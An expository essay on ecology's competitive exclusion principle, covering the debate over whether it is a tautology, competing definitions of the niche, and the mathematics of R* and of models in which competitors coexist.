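The ecologist Robert Henry Peters argued in *Tautology in Evolution and Ecology* (*American Naturalist*, 1976) that much of ecology relies on tautologies. He judged theories by whether they make predictions that observation could show to be false. He argued that competitive exclusion, like natural selection, fails this test because it elaborates axioms and predicts nothing. He conceded that tautologies can be useful as logical aids. *Tautology 3*, a 2009 post on the blog Evolving Thoughts, traces his criterion to the logical positivists, philosophers who held that a meaningful statement must be either true by logic or checkable by experience.

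Ferguson, Caplan, Castrodeza and the botanist G. Ledyard Stebbins replied in the same journal in 1976 and 1977. Mary B. Williams had set out evolutionary theory as a system of axioms in 1970. The strongest argument, which Evolving Thoughts attributes to Stebbins, is that this did not make evolution a tautology, because her work showed only that evolution is the expected result if the conditions described by the axioms are met.

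The argument works equally well for competitive exclusion. Peters was right that the deduction only draws out what is in the axioms. But an ecologist is making claims about the pond when she says that phosphate alone limits the two diatoms in Linsley Pond, that no predator favours either of them and that neither arrives from outside. Together with the theorem, these claims yield a prediction about the shells in the mud, and that prediction can be wrong.

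Peters answered his critics in 1978, in a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the blog post. He accepted that a specific theory can make predictions if it defines fitness independently of survival, for instance as the capacity to burrow. But he argued that if that theory fails, the general theory is unaffected, since "the fittest are, always and only, those which survive". Likewise, if the diatom *Melosira* survives contrary to the prediction, the ecologist gives up a claim about phosphate or predators and keeps the theorem.

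This seems correct, but it leaves little to argue about. Peters himself says that ecologists can use the general principle to build specific theories that make predictions, which is roughly what a useful logical aid should do. So he and Stebbins differ mainly over whether to call the general principle a scientific theory. Peters's criticism still applies to anyone who presents the theorem by itself as a discovery about nature. Brady thought Peters's real complaint was that nobody had formulated these concepts in a way that allowed a good test, and that Peters had confused matters by complaining that they lacked empirical content.

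### "Survival of the fittest"

Peters had good reason to treat natural selection and competitive exclusion together. According to Mallet, they are the same process, since both depend entirely on differences in growth per head. Both have also been called tautologies. The biologist C. H. Waddington wrote in 1960 that natural selection had turned out to be a tautology, in which the fittest individuals, defined as those that leave the most offspring, leave the most offspring. He still considered it a powerful means of explanation. Brady replied that using it as an explanation is like explaining deafness as an impairment of the hearing.

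Biologists can avoid the tautology by defining fitness separately from survival. Stephen Jay Gould proposed judging an animal's design as an engineer would, so that a thick coat makes a mammoth fitter in a cold climate whether or not the mammoth survives. Philosophers redefined fitness as the number of offspring an organism can be expected to leave, instead of the number it actually leaves. If one of two identical twins dies in an accident and the other has ten children, their fitness may have been the same. On this definition the fittest do not always survive, and the sentence Peters based his 1978 reply on is false.

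Gould was answering the journalist Tom Bethell, who had also objected that a mutation might make a wolf faster, which an engineer would approve of, but the extra strain might then kill the wolf with a heart attack. Bethell concluded that biologists can recognize fitness only by seeing which animals survive. Brady thought Gould never dealt with this objection, because Bethell was asking how anyone could test the theory and Gould showed only that it is not a tautology.

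The objection is weaker if biologists measure fitness in some animals and use it to predict what will happen to others. They could record how many offspring fast and slow wolves leave in one valley, including wolves that die of heart attacks, and use the figures to predict whether fast wolves will become more common in a similar valley. The measurement involves survival, but not the survival they are trying to predict. An ecologist can do the same with competition coefficients by estimating them in one set of cultures and predicting the outcome in another.

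### What ecologists' own tests show

Eliot admits there are serious reasons to regard the principle as a logical truth, mainly because it follows from one version of the Lotka–Volterra equations. But he recommends judging its meaning by how ecologists use it. They have tested it repeatedly, starting with Park's beetle experiments, and he infers that they must understand "niche" in a way that allows two species' niches to overlap permanently.

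Two of his examples had negative results. Jonathan Silvertown reported in 1983 that competitive exclusion and niche separation were not important among the plants of limestone pavement, and he could not establish why they coexist there. R. G. Kullberg found in 1982 that many algae persisted together in a very uniform environment, which he called "paradoxical" given the principle. If Kullberg had thought that "complete competitors" meant species that cannot coexist, he would have had no reason to be surprised.

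Eliot has a good answer to the complaint that the principle is true by definition, but his examples are weaker evidence that anyone would give it up. Silvertown's conclusion was about how much exclusion matters in one habitat, which is a finding about where the principle applies, and a paradox needs explaining but doesn't refute the principle.

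## Whether complete competitors can be identified before one excludes the other

The survival of many kinds of algae in uniform water is a paradox only if the algae compete for the same things. The principle makes a prediction about two species only when someone can establish, without waiting to see which survives, that they compete for the same things. One way to judge a definition of "same niche" is to imagine two ecologists who work separately, never see the species together, and have to decide whether the two species share a niche. If the ecologists often disagree, each can later claim that the outcome was what the principle predicted.

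### Elton's role in the community

Hardin's conditions refer to the niche in Elton's sense, meaning an animal's relations to its food and its enemies. The philosopher Justus (2019), in *Ecological Theory and the Superfluous Niche*, quotes Elton's advice that an ecologist who says "there goes a badger" should think of the badger's place in its community, as if he had said "there goes the vicar". Elton's examples of niches vary in breadth. He diagrammed the niche of "small sapsuckers" on young pine trees, which includes plant-lice and other insects. He also suggested treating all carnivores that eat small mammals as filling one niche, distinct from those that eat insects.

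Two ecologists could apply this definition correctly and still disagree. Eliot mentions nightjars and insect-eating bats, which have very different bodies but overlapping niches. An ecologist who describes their role as catching flying insects at night would say they share a niche, while one who distinguishes hunters of large moths from hunters of midges might say they do not. A supporter of the principle can adopt the finer description if both animals persist in the same wood, or the broader description if one disappears.

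The ecologists could avoid this by agreeing on the level of detail in advance, but Elton's definition does not tell them which level to choose. If they choose a broad level, the principle is false, since many woods contain several species of bird that eat insects. Elton allowed more than one species in a niche, as Justus points out, and did not use the concept to explain competition. He supported Gause's contention at the 1944 symposium, but he could not have derived it from his definition.

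In *The Ecological Niche*, a later version of his argument, Justus accepts that a more precise description of roles could reveal competitors. For example, an exact record of what lions and hyenas eat would show that they compete. But even a complete list would not show whether prey is what limits their numbers.

### Hutchinson's region

Hutchinson's definition is more exact. A species' fundamental niche is the set of conditions in which it could persist indefinitely without competitors. An ecologist can map part of it by growing the species alone at different temperatures, light levels and phosphate concentrations, and recording where the population survives. Another ecologist can repeat the experiment, so the two should agree about the variables they both measured.

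Ecologists have no fixed list of variables to compare, however. Hutchinson's definition of the niche included everything that affects the species, so two algae that match in temperature, light and phosphate might still differ in their tolerance of salt or their resistance to a particular fungus. Ecologists can establish that two niches differ with one measurement, but to establish that the niches are the same, they would have to check an endless list of variables. This is why Begon and his colleagues thought it impossible to prove the absence of a difference.

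Even a short list of variables produces too many combinations to test. Testing five levels of each of three variables in every combination takes 125 cultures per species, and with ten variables it takes nearly ten million. Justus adds that the niches of two species almost always involve different variables. A louse that lives on only one of two bird species matters only to that species' niche, so a determined supporter of the principle could usually find a difference quickly.

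The map shows where each species can persist but not how well it does there, so it cannot show which of two species would win where their niches overlap. It also omits each species' effects on its surroundings. Leibold and Frans, in *Re-revisiting the Niche Concept*, describe two consumers that share two resources. One consumer needs slightly more of the first resource than its rival does, and the other needs slightly more of the second. They can coexist if each consumes proportionately more of the resource that limits it more, and if the resources are supplied in suitable proportions. Two species can therefore coexist even if their niches, in Hutchinson's sense, are nearly the same.

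Mapping where species live in the wild does not solve the problem because it reveals the realized niche, the part of the fundamental niche that a species still occupies when competitors are present. Hutchinson expected competitive exclusion to divide any overlap between two species' fundamental niches, and he called the part left to each species its realized niche. Justus concludes that the concept of the realized niche assumes the principle and so cannot support it.

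Leibold and Frans show that a field survey can be badly misleading. Suppose one plant is most common at the wet end of a valley and another at the dry end. They may have different fundamental niches and not compete. Or both may grow best at the wet end, with the stronger competitor forcing the other into drier ground. The survey would look the same in both cases. Ecologists could tell the difference by removing one species and watching whether the other spreads.

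### The same limiting factors

The ecologists need a much shorter list of factors if they ask only what limits the two populations. They can test whether phosphate limits an alga by adding phosphate and seeing whether the alga grows faster. Hutchinson listed what planktonic algae are known to need. Most can live on sources of carbon, nitrogen, sulphur and phosphorus together with some of 14 other elements, and some species also need one or more of three vitamins. The ecologists would therefore have 21 substances to add one at a time, and 210 pairs to add in case two run short together.

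Ecologists can list everything that limits an alga in a flask, because they mixed the medium themselves and know that the flask contains no predators. They can't be sure that such a list is complete for a lake, where a virus or a grazing animal may also limit the alga. But this uncertainty is more manageable than the one in Hutchinson's definition, because a difference in salt tolerance no longer counts unless it affects how the algae limit themselves and each other.

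The ecologists can also detect a factor that they have overlooked. Suppose a flask can support 1000 cells of species A and already contains 500, so A is growing at half its maximum rate per head. They add 200 more cells of A to one copy of the flask and 200 cells of species B to another. In the first flask A's growth should fall to 1 − 700/1000 = 0.3 of its maximum. If it falls to 0.3 in the second flask as well, a cell of B limits A as much as another cell of A does. If it falls only to 0.4, a cell of B counts for half as much:

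1 − (500 + 200α)/1000 = 0.4, so α = 0.5

If the two species take up equal amounts of phosphate, something besides phosphate must limit A, even if nobody knows what it is. The ecologists have to repeat the experiment with the species' roles reversed, and at several densities in case the equations do not fit. Each measurement takes only a short period of growth, so the ecologists can finish long before either species excludes the other.

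Savile's objection to the principle shows why the definition of complete competitors matters. In *Limitations of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Savile (1960) reported that related Arctic plants with "extremely similar requirements" often grow together. He thought that the severe physical environment frequently overrode competition there. If having the same requirements makes species complete competitors, these plants come close to being an exception. But if complete competitors must also use up something they share, and frost keeps these plants too sparse to do so, they don't qualify. A supporter of the principle who argues this should be able to show that removing a plant's neighbours does not improve its growth.

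To test the principle, ecologists must agree on whether two species coexist as well as on whether they compete. The biologist Francisco Ayala kept two species of fruit fly together, *Drosophila serrata* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, and reported in 1969 that they had apparently reached an equilibrium. As Antonovics and Ford (1972) recount in *Criteria for the Validation or Invalidation of the Competitive Exclusion Principle*, he compared their numbers with the maximum each species reached alone and found that the Volterra equations did not predict a stable mixture. He concluded that the principle was false. R. Borowsky reanalysed the data, denied that the equilibrium was stable, and attributed the low numbers to short-term changes in temperature. Even if Ayala was right, his results refuted the equations, not the principle. Refuting the principle would also require independent evidence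 that the flies were complete competitors.

### If no two things are equal

Hardin used the axiom of inequality, that no two things or processes are precisely equal, to guarantee that one of two competitors always multiplies faster. But the axiom also implies that no two species have precisely the same niche, so no pair ever meets his condition that they "do the same thing". Without the axiom, two species could share a niche exactly, but they could also multiply at exactly the same rate, and then he could not conclude that one must displace the other.

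Hardin's remark that the axiom is often trivial for objects does not help him, because "doing the same thing" in Elton's sense refers to processes, such as feeding and escaping from enemies. He would need a reason to ignore small differences in feeding but not in multiplication.

The axiom that no two things are equal also weakens some apparent evidence for the principle. In 1917 Grinnell described the niche of the California thrasher and called it "axiomatic" that no two species settled in one fauna have precisely the same niche relationships. If no two things are equal, this is true whether or not the species compete, and it is just as true of two birds on different continents. Ecologists therefore learn nothing about exclusion from finding some difference between every two species that live together. They would have to show that such species differ more than they would if competition had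 not affected which species live together.

Defining complete competitors by their limiting factors avoids most of the dilemma. Two algae can both be limited only by phosphate even if one needs slightly less of it. That difference decides which one wins. Depending on phosphate "in the same way" must then mean that phosphate alone limits the growth of both, not that they use it equally well. The axiom may still imply that a little extra iron would help one alga more than the other, but this does not matter if the difference is too small to let the weaker alga recover when rare. The ecologists can check this with the flask experiment.

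Cole's 1960 reply to Hardin in *Science*, as Armstrong and McGehee describe it, raises a different objection from this dilemma. Cole argued that every real species has a finite population and will eventually die out through chance fluctuations in its numbers. If so, no two species can coexist indefinitely, not even an oak and a trout, and the conclusion of Hardin's maxim is true of every pair of species, whether or not they compete.

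Armstrong and McGehee accepted that equations like Volterra's cannot prove that species will coexist for ever, and proposed looking for strong tendencies towards coexistence instead. This answers Cole well, because the oak and the trout have no tendency to eliminate each other, even though chance will eventually eliminate both. It also means that ecologists cannot treat an extinction as support for the principle until they have ruled out chance.

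### The ghost of competition past

Similar species that live together sometimes hardly compete because they eat different things. A supporter of the principle can say that they used to compete and that natural selection made their diets diverge. Hardin's prediction about species that meet allows for such divergence. Connell's *Diversity and the coevolution of competitors, or the ghost of competition past* (1980) gave this kind of explanation its nickname. The danger is that ecologists can then treat both the presence and the absence of competition today as evidence that species compete or once did.

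Connell doubted that competitors would usually shape each other's evolution. A predator depends on its prey, so the two have to live in the same places and can evolve in response to each other. Competitors do not need each other and may meet only occasionally. He argued that greater diversity makes their meetings less consistent. If a wood contains two equally common kinds of tree, mixed at random, half of a tree's neighbours belong to the other kind. With 50 equally common kinds, each of the others makes up only 2 percent of its neighbours, so no single competitor has much influence on how it evolves.

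Removing one species is a useful test for current competition, but it cannot confirm that two species now use different resources because they once competed. If the remaining species quickly takes over the food the other ate, the two were still competing. If nothing changes, they may have stopped competing thousands of years ago, or they may never have competed.

Better evidence would come from places where each species lives alone. Suppose two finch species eat seeds of different sizes on islands they share, but each eats medium-sized seeds on islands where the other has never lived. We would expect this pattern if the species had competed in the past, provided the islands offer similar seeds. The ecologist should also show that the birds inherit the difference. If finches from the shared islands readily eat medium-sized seeds when the other species is absent, they may eat different seeds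 on those islands only to avoid a current competitor.

Lack's work on the Galápagos finches suggests another explanation that the ecologist would have to exclude. He found that the birds use differences in their beaks to recognise their own species, and at first he thought this was why the differences existed. Recognition matters most where two species live side by side, so it could also make beaks diverge on shared islands. To tell the explanations apart, she could check whether birds with intermediate beaks starve more often when seeds are scarce, or only have trouble finding the right mate.

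### Doing without the niche

Justus thinks ecologists should stop looking for a better definition of the niche, because the concept contributes nothing to the theory of competition. He examined how Gause used it. Gause linked the competition coefficient α to whether two species occupy the same niche, but never explained how to tell niches apart or how to calculate α from them. The "vacant places" in Gause's account of the equations measure only how much further a population can grow, so they are not niches.

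Other theorists did not rely on the niche concept. In 1932 Lotka showed, without mentioning niches, that competitors could coexist by using different foods. According to Justus, Tilman's influential 1982 book on competition for resources contains the word "niche" four times, always as a label that other people used. Leibold and Frans count Justus and Wakil, who wrote a paper together in 2021, among the critics who would abandon the concept altogether.

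Leibold and Frans defend the concept of the niche by separating it from the exclusion claim. They describe a species' niche as its relationship with its environment, including both the conditions it needs to grow and its effects on those conditions. The claim that species with the same niche cannot coexist is then a hypothesis about niches rather than part of their definition, so ecologists can study niches without accepting the principle. Species that coexist may be alike in some respects and different in others.

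Justus had already criticised an earlier version of this definition, which Leibold and Jonathan Chase published in 2003. To draw such a niche, an ecologist has to know the resource levels at which the population stops growing and how fast each individual uses up the resources. Once she has put these facts into a population model, calling them a niche adds nothing to it.

The word "niche" may well be redundant, but that does not make the principle harder to test. A redundant name for a set of measurements does no harm if an ecologist makes the measurements before mixing the species. Both sides agree that the measurements are what matter. Dropping the word would at least stop people from switching between its meanings, but it would not reveal whether a limiting factor is missing from the list. Leibold and Frans admit that the relevant traits are hard to measure, so ecologists often use substitutes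 such as body size. Two ecologists could easily agree that two species have the same body size and both be wrong about whether the species compete.

### Two strains of one microbe

Hidden differences are much less of a problem if a microbiologist makes the competitors herself. Suppose she produces a second strain of a bacterium, with a single mutation that helps it take up glucose. She keeps both strains in a well-stirred vessel, with a steady supply of a medium in which only glucose runs short. Using strains rather than species is consistent with Hardin's view, since he applied the principle even to alternative versions of a gene.

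The strains share a niche on Elton's definition, because both live on sugar. But an ecologist using that definition might also say they shared a niche if the mutation had instead let one strain digest a second sugar, even though the strains could then coexist. Their niches differ slightly on Hutchinson's definition, because the mutant can persist on less glucose. Someone who insisted on identical niches would therefore have to say that the principle does not apply to these strains, although they are one of the clearest possible cases of competition.

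On the limiting-factor definition, glucose limits both strains, and the microbiologist can predict the winner. It should be the strain that can persist at the lower level of glucose, a rule that Simha and colleagues credit to Tilman. If the mutant gains 1 percent on the original strain in each generation, the time it takes to go from equal numbers to a million to one is

ln 1,000,000 / ln 1.01 ≈ 1,390 generations

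or about 200 days at seven generations a day. She still has to check what else the mutation does. The mutant might release a waste product that the original strain can eat, for example, so she should find out whether either strain can grow in medium that the other has already used.

Suppose that the second strain differs from the first only in a neutral marker, such as a gene that changes the colour of its colonies without affecting its growth. The strains would share a niche under any of the three definitions. But neither has an advantage, so the equations do not predict that either will die out. Armstrong and McGehee show that Volterra's model then has a line of equilibria, on which the strains can remain in any proportions, so a strain that becomes rare does not recover.

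Whether this pair fits the principle depends on how the principle is worded. The strains do not coexist if coexistence means that each can recover when rare, but neither displaces the other except by chance. Armstrong and McGehee chose the weaker requirement, counting a model as showing competitive exclusion if it has no tendency towards coexistence, even when no species has to die out.

Chance would take a very long time to remove one of the strains from a large vessel. In a standard model of random reproduction, two equally common neutral strains totaling N cells coexist for an average of about 1.4N generations before one is lost. With 100 million cells, that is 140 million generations, or roughly 55,000 years, and a useful new mutation would almost certainly determine the outcome first. With 100 cells, it is only about 20 days. The microbiologist can tell chance from a real advantage by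 repeating the experiment from equal numbers. If only chance is involved, the marked strain should win about half the trials, whereas in large populations a strain that is better at taking up glucose should win nearly all of them.

So species that are more alike do not always exclude each other faster. Carmel, Kunin and colleagues (2017) account for this by distinguishing niche overlap from similarity in competitive ability. Both pairs of strains have completely or almost completely overlapping niches, but only the pair with the neutral marker is evenly matched. In *Self-organized similarity, the evolutionary emergence of groups of similar species*, Scheffer and van Nes (2006) used a model derived from classical competition theory and found that species can coexist if they are sufficiently different or sufficiently similar. This undermines Hardin's habit of inferring a hidden difference whenever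 two species both persist, since their similarity may explain why they have persisted for so long.

The neutral strains compete as completely as any two strains could, but they cannot test whether complete competitors recover when rare. If the marker has no effect, a cell's prospects do not depend on its colour, so cells of the rarer colour cannot do better on average than the others. If they did, the microbiologist would have to conclude that the marker was not neutral. The strains that differ in their uptake of glucose can provide a test, because she can establish beforehand that glucose alone limits both, and it would not be a contradiction if the slower strain recovered when she made it rare.

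## What the mathematics proves and which assumptions it needs

When glucose alone limits two strains, whether one will disappear still depends on how each strain's growth responds to glucose, how else the strains affect each other, and whether conditions stay the same. Mathematicians have proved that the weaker competitor must die out under one set of assumptions about these factors. They have also built models in which one of the assumptions is false and the competitors coexist.

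### Two species on one resource

Let R be the amount of a resource that is free for either species to use, and suppose that each population's growth rate per head is

bR − m

Here b is the extra growth from each unit of the resource, and m is the rate at which the population would decline without the resource. Gains and losses balance when R = m/b, a level ecologists call R* ("R-star"). The population grows when the available resource is above R* and shrinks when it is below.

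If species 1 has b = 0.5 and m = 0.1 a day, its R* is 0.2. If species 2 has b = 1 and m = 0.3 a day, its R* is 0.3. When R is 1, species 2 grows by 0.7 a day per head and species 1 by 0.4. But both use up the resource as they multiply. At R = 0.4 they grow equally fast, and at R = 0.25 species 1 still grows while species 2 shrinks. If species 1 settles at a steady number, it leaves R at 0.2. Species 2 then declines by 0.1 a day per head, which halves its numbers about every week.

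Species 2 dies out even if the resource level never settles. The growth rate per head is the rate of change of the logarithm of the population, so dividing each species' growth rate by its b gives

(1/b₁) d(ln N₁)/dt = R − R₁*

(1/b₂) d(ln N₂)/dt = R − R₂*

Both species experience the same R, so it disappears when we subtract the second equation from the first:

d/dt [(ln N₁)/b₁ − (ln N₂)/b₂] = R₂* − R₁*

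With the numbers above, 2 ln N₁ − ln N₂ rises by 0.1 every day, however R fluctuates. It can go on rising for ever only if N₁ grows without limit or N₂ falls towards zero. A finite resource cannot support an unlimited population, so species 2 must die out.

For example, suppose R is 0.5 on one day in four and 0.1 on the other three. When R is 0.5, species 2 grows by 0.2 and species 1 by 0.15. On each day when R is 0.1, species 2 shrinks by 0.2 and species 1 by 0.05. Over the four days, species 1 has no net growth and species 2 shrinks by 0.4, even though species 2 grows faster when R is 0.5.

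Volterra proved in 1928 that when any number of species live on a single resource in this way, only one can survive. The survivor is the species with the lowest R*, though Volterra wrote the condition differently.

### More species than resources

The same method works with several resources, as long as there are more species than resources and each resource adds to growth in proportion to its amount. We give each species a weight, positive or negative, and add up the weighted logarithms of the populations. The resources cancel if the weights satisfy one equation per resource. There are more weights than equations, so there is always a solution in which the weights are not all zero. With those weights, the sum changes at a constant rate that depends only on the weights and the loss rates.

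Imagine three birds and two foods. The first bird eats seeds and grows by S − 0.2 a day, where S is the amount of free seed. The second eats insects and grows by I − 0.2. The third eats both and grows by 0.5S + 0.5I − 0.15. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, both foods cancel:

d/dt [ln N₁ + ln N₂ − 2 ln N₃] = −0.2 − 0.2 + 0.3 = −0.1

The third bird's population cannot grow without limit, so this sum can keep falling only if at least one of the two specialists declines towards zero. If the third bird's loss rate were 0.25 instead of 0.15, the sum would rise by 0.1 a day, and the third bird would die out.

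At a loss rate of exactly 0.2, the sum would never change, and all three birds might persist. But nothing would restore the sum after a disturbance, so the birds would have no tendency to coexist. In *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion*, McGehee and Armstrong (1977) use a suggestion from the mathematician Floris Takens to prove that no community of this kind, including those with such ties, has a range of population sizes, all above zero, to which it returns after being disturbed.

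### The assumptions

Hening and Nguyen (2018), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle in Stochastic Environments*, list the assumptions that such proofs usually make. In plain terms, they are:

- Growth is linear, meaning that an extra unit of a resource always adds the same amount to a species' growth rate per head.
- The species affect each other only by using up resources.
- The environment does not change the species' gains and losses, either regularly or at random.
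- The resources run out as the populations grow, so no population can grow without limit.
- Only total numbers matter. Individuals of a species do not differ in ways that affect competition, and the resource and the habitat are uniform.

The proof must assume that the populations can't grow without limit, because otherwise a difference in growth doesn't imply an extinction. If R stayed at 1 no matter how many individuals there were, both species in the first example would increase forever. The quantity 2 ln N₁ − ln N₂ would still rise by 0.1 a day, but neither species would go extinct.

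The assumption that each resource is uniform matters because two predator species can coexist on one prey species if one eats the larvae and the other eats the adults (Haigh and Maynard Smith, 1972). A supporter of the principle can reasonably count larvae and adults as two resources if she does so before knowing how many predator species survive.

### Growth that levels off

In *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, Armstrong and McGehee (1976) objected most strongly to the assumption of linear growth. Some of the other assumptions can nearly be met in an experiment by keeping bacteria in a well-stirred vessel under constant conditions. But every organism has a maximum growth rate, however much food it gets. They thought earlier authors had assumed linear growth only because it made the mathematics easier.

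Whether this matters depends on how the resource is renewed. In a closed container, where every unit of nutrient is either free or in an organism, the species with the lowest R* wins even if growth levels off. Armstrong and McGehee's 1980 paper, *Competitive Exclusion*, proves this assuming that more nutrient always means faster growth. If the free nutrient is below the best competitor's R*, every species shrinks and releases nutrient. If it is exactly at that level, the best competitor holds steady and the others shrink, so the free nutrient still rises. Once it is above that level, it cannot fall below it again, so the best competitor keeps growing until it has brought the free nutrient down to its own R*, where no other species can survive.

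Prey are different, because they take time to multiply. The 1980 paper describes two predators that eat the same prey. If R is now the number of prey, their growth rates per head are roughly:

predator 1: 0.15R/(R + 50) − 0.1

predator 2: 0.001R − 0.11

Predator 1 needs 100 prey to hold steady and predator 2 needs 110, but this does not guarantee that predator 1 wins. When predator 1 lives alone with the prey, both populations repeatedly boom and crash. Predator 1 gets little benefit from the booms because its growth levels off when prey are plentiful, so it needs more than 100 prey on average to break even over a cycle.

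In a simplified cycle with 50 prey for half the time and 250 for the other half, predator 1 would shrink by 0.025 and then grow by 0.025, breaking even. The prey would average 150, and at that average predator 2 increases by 0.04. When predator 2 lives alone with the prey, the prey settle at 110, which is more than predator 1 needs. Each predator can therefore increase when it is rare. When Armstrong and McGehee added a few of predator 2 to a simulated cycle of predator 1 and its prey, all three populations settled into a lasting cycle.

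When more than two populations interact, the ability of each to increase when rare is not enough to prove coexistence. Each population might recover whenever it becomes rare, yet come closer to extinction in every cycle. McGehee and Armstrong ruled this out for two predators and one prey by finding a range of population sizes, all safely above zero, that the three populations can never leave. A. L. Koch had already seen this kind of coexistence in a computer simulation in 1974, and J. D. Zicarelli proved in 1975 that any number of predators can coexist on one prey.

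The predators can coexist this way only under certain conditions. According to Wilson and Abrams (2005), in *Coexistence of cycling and dispersing consumer species*, the predator with the lower R* must also be the one whose feeding is less linear and so drives the cycles. The difference in R* must also be small enough. In the simplified cycle, a linear predator that needed 160 prey would still die out, because there are only 150 on average. So exclusion can still happen when growth is not linear, and an ecologist who knows the growth curves can calculate whether it will.

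### Any number of species on four resources

In 1976, Armstrong and McGehee showed that this result is possible with resources such as space or nutrients, which are either free or in use, as well as with living prey, which have their own population dynamics. They built their model from two simpler ones.

In the first, any number of species can share the same resource if each has its own growing season and dies back sharply outside it, because each then finds plenty of the resource during its season. In the second, three species compete for three resources in a constant environment, and their competition keeps their numbers cycling endlessly. The mathematician Stephen Smale had shown that such cycles are possible.

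Armstrong and McGehee then used the cycle in place of the seasons. They added species that all share a fourth resource, and made each one grow only when two of the first three resources were at particular levels. Each added species therefore grows in its own part of the cycle, although nothing outside the community changes. We can divide the cycle into as many parts as we like, so any number of species can coexist on the four resources.

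An unlimited number of real species could not do this. A species whose season lasts a tenth of the cycle has to grow more than nine times as fast during that season as it declines during the rest, and one whose season lasts a hundredth of the cycle has to grow more than 99 times as fast. Armstrong and McGehee said they had chosen the details to make the proof easier, not for biological realism. But one valid example was enough to show that the other assumptions do not imply exclusion without the assumption of linear growth.

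They proposed saving the principle by restricting it to species that coexist at fixed numbers. This version is easier to defend, as the opening example shows. Species 1 holds steady only when R is 0.2 and species 2 only when R is 0.3, so they cannot both hold steady. McGehee and Armstrong proved that more species than resources can never coexist at a stable equilibrium, whether or not growth is linear. Even if two species had the same R*, an arbitrarily small change in their growth rates would leave no equilibrium where both survive, whereas a stable equilibrium would only shift.

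This version of the principle no longer depends on linear growth, but it does not apply to populations that fluctuate, as most plankton do. Armstrong and McGehee also considered a predator and its prey to coexist if they persist in a cycle forever, so by their standard the restricted principle does not rule out all coexistence.

### Random environments

An unpredictable environment does not necessarily help the weaker competitor. Hening and Nguyen modeled species whose per-capita growth rates depend linearly on resources, and added random fluctuations to each species' growth in proportion to its numbers. They proved that if there are more species than resources, at least one species dies out with probability one.

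The jolts can change which species wins. A population that falls by 20 percent and then rises by 20 percent ends up at 96 percent of its original size, so variation acts like an extra loss. In Hening and Nguyen's model, the jolts raise the effective loss rate by half their variance. If this variance were 0.12 a day for species 1 in our example and zero for species 2, species 1's effective loss rate would be 0.16 instead of 0.1. Its R* would rise from 0.2 to 0.32, and species 2, whose R* is 0.3, would win.

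If one species' growth also levels off, the same jolts can let two species coexist on one nutrient. The jolts make the amount of free nutrient fluctuate, so the species whose growth levels off needs more of it on average, like the predator in the cycle. The other species can live on the surplus if its loss rate is within a certain range. Hening and Nguyen also found coexistence with linear growth when the jolts increase more than proportionally with a population's size. But they accept the ecologist Peter Chesson's comment that the biological meaning of this is unclear.

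Their most surprising example has linear growth, one resource and an environment that switches at random between two states. R* is 3 for species 1 and 3.5 for species 2 in the first state, and 0.1 and 0.2 in the second. Species 1 would eliminate species 2 if either state lasted, but both persist when the environment keeps switching.

The explanation is that species 2 can grow faster than species 1 just after a switch from the first state to the second. When species 1 has settled alone in the first state, 3 units of the resource are free. If the second state then begins, each unit adds 4 to the growth rate of species 2 but only 2 to that of species 1. A few individuals of species 2 would at first grow at a rate of 4 × 3 − 0.8 = 11.2, compared with 2 × 3 − 0.2 = 5.8 for species 1. Both rates would fall as the resource ran down.

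This example is closer to Hutchinson's idea that a changing environment favours different species in turn than Hening and Nguyen suggest. They present it as a case in which one species is unfavoured at all times, but species 2 is unfavoured only in the sense that it would eventually lose in either state. Just after the switch, it grows nearly twice as fast as its rival. The example is also delicate, because each species increases at an average rate of only about 0.005 when rare.

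The proof of exclusion fails here because the relative value of the resource to the two species changes. In the first state, a unit of the resource adds the same amount to both species' growth rates, but in the second it adds twice as much to species 2's, so no single pair of weights can cancel the resource in both states. If the weather changed only the loss rates or the supply of the resource, the same weights would work throughout, and Hening and Nguyen prove that one species would still die out unless the two were exactly tied. The assumption of a constant environment is therefore stricter than necessary.

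### Consumers that interfere with one another

Suppose members of species 1 in our first example fight one another when they are numerous, and that this raises the species' loss rate from 0.1 to 0.2 when it lives alone. It then stops growing at R = 0.4, and species 2 can increase because it needs only 0.3. When species 1 is rare, its members seldom meet, so it can increase at the resource level of 0.3 that species 2 leaves. Each species can therefore recover when rare, although they share one resource and growth is still linear in that resource.

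Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, found something similar by modelling the hunt. A consumer that meets a prey animal chases it until it escapes or is caught. If only one consumer can chase each animal, two consumer species cannot coexist at constant numbers. If a second member of the same species can join the chase, they can coexist, even when one species' death rate is 8 percent higher and the two are otherwise identical. This is probably because two hunters then spend their time on a single catch, which happens more often in a common species, so each species limits its own growth more than the other's.

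Wang and Liu call this a violation of the principle, and it is one if only food counts as a limiting factor. But crowding within each species also affects that species' growth and depends on its numbers, so it is a limiting factor too. The two consumers therefore have three limiting factors, the prey and the crowding within each species, which is consistent with a principle that says there cannot be more species than limiting factors.

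The principle still fails in some cases even if we count limiting factors instead of foods. We could count two limiting factors for Zicarelli's predators, the number of prey and the rate at which the prey multiply. But *Competitive Exclusion* points out that his proof allows any number of predators to coexist on those two.

### Twelve formulations and a stricter one

Ecologists usually state the principle without most of these assumptions. Palmer (1994), in *Variation in Species Richness*, quoted a selection of twelve published definitions. Several say that two species cannot have the same niche. One rules out coexistence when species share one resource that is too scarce to meet their needs. Another, by Odum, defines competitive exclusion as the elimination of one species by another through competition, which describes a process without claiming that it must happen. None of the twelve mentions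 how growth depends on the resource, so none states the theorem.

Palmer proposed his own version, in which competition eliminates all but one species if seven conditions hold. An ecologist could check several of these conditions separately, including that one resource limits growth, that the environment is the same everywhere, and that no individuals arrive from outside.

Two of Palmer's other conditions are more troublesome. One is that there has been enough time for exclusion, which is as open-ended as Hardin's "ultimately" unless someone calculates the time in advance. The other is that rarer species are not disproportionately favoured. Two species coexist only if each does better when rare than when common, so this condition alone comes close to ruling out coexistence.

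Palmer also requires the environment to stay constant over time, and he counts changes that the species themselves cause as violations. The cycling predators are therefore not an exception to his version of the principle. He concluded that nature must violate his conditions, because many species do coexist, and he treated most of the 120 explanations of diversity he had collected as descriptions of how it does so. This is a useful way to organize the explanations, but it means that almost no observation could refute his version.

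Kalmykov and Kalmykov (2012), in *A mechanistic verification of the competitive exclusion principle*, thought that even Palmer's version was false. They simulated plants spreading over a grid of hexagonal cells, each with room for one plant. Two species were identical except that species 1 always won when both tried to enter the same cell. Each plant left gaps between its offspring, so each species could spread through the other's gaps. In some runs both survived indefinitely in equal numbers.

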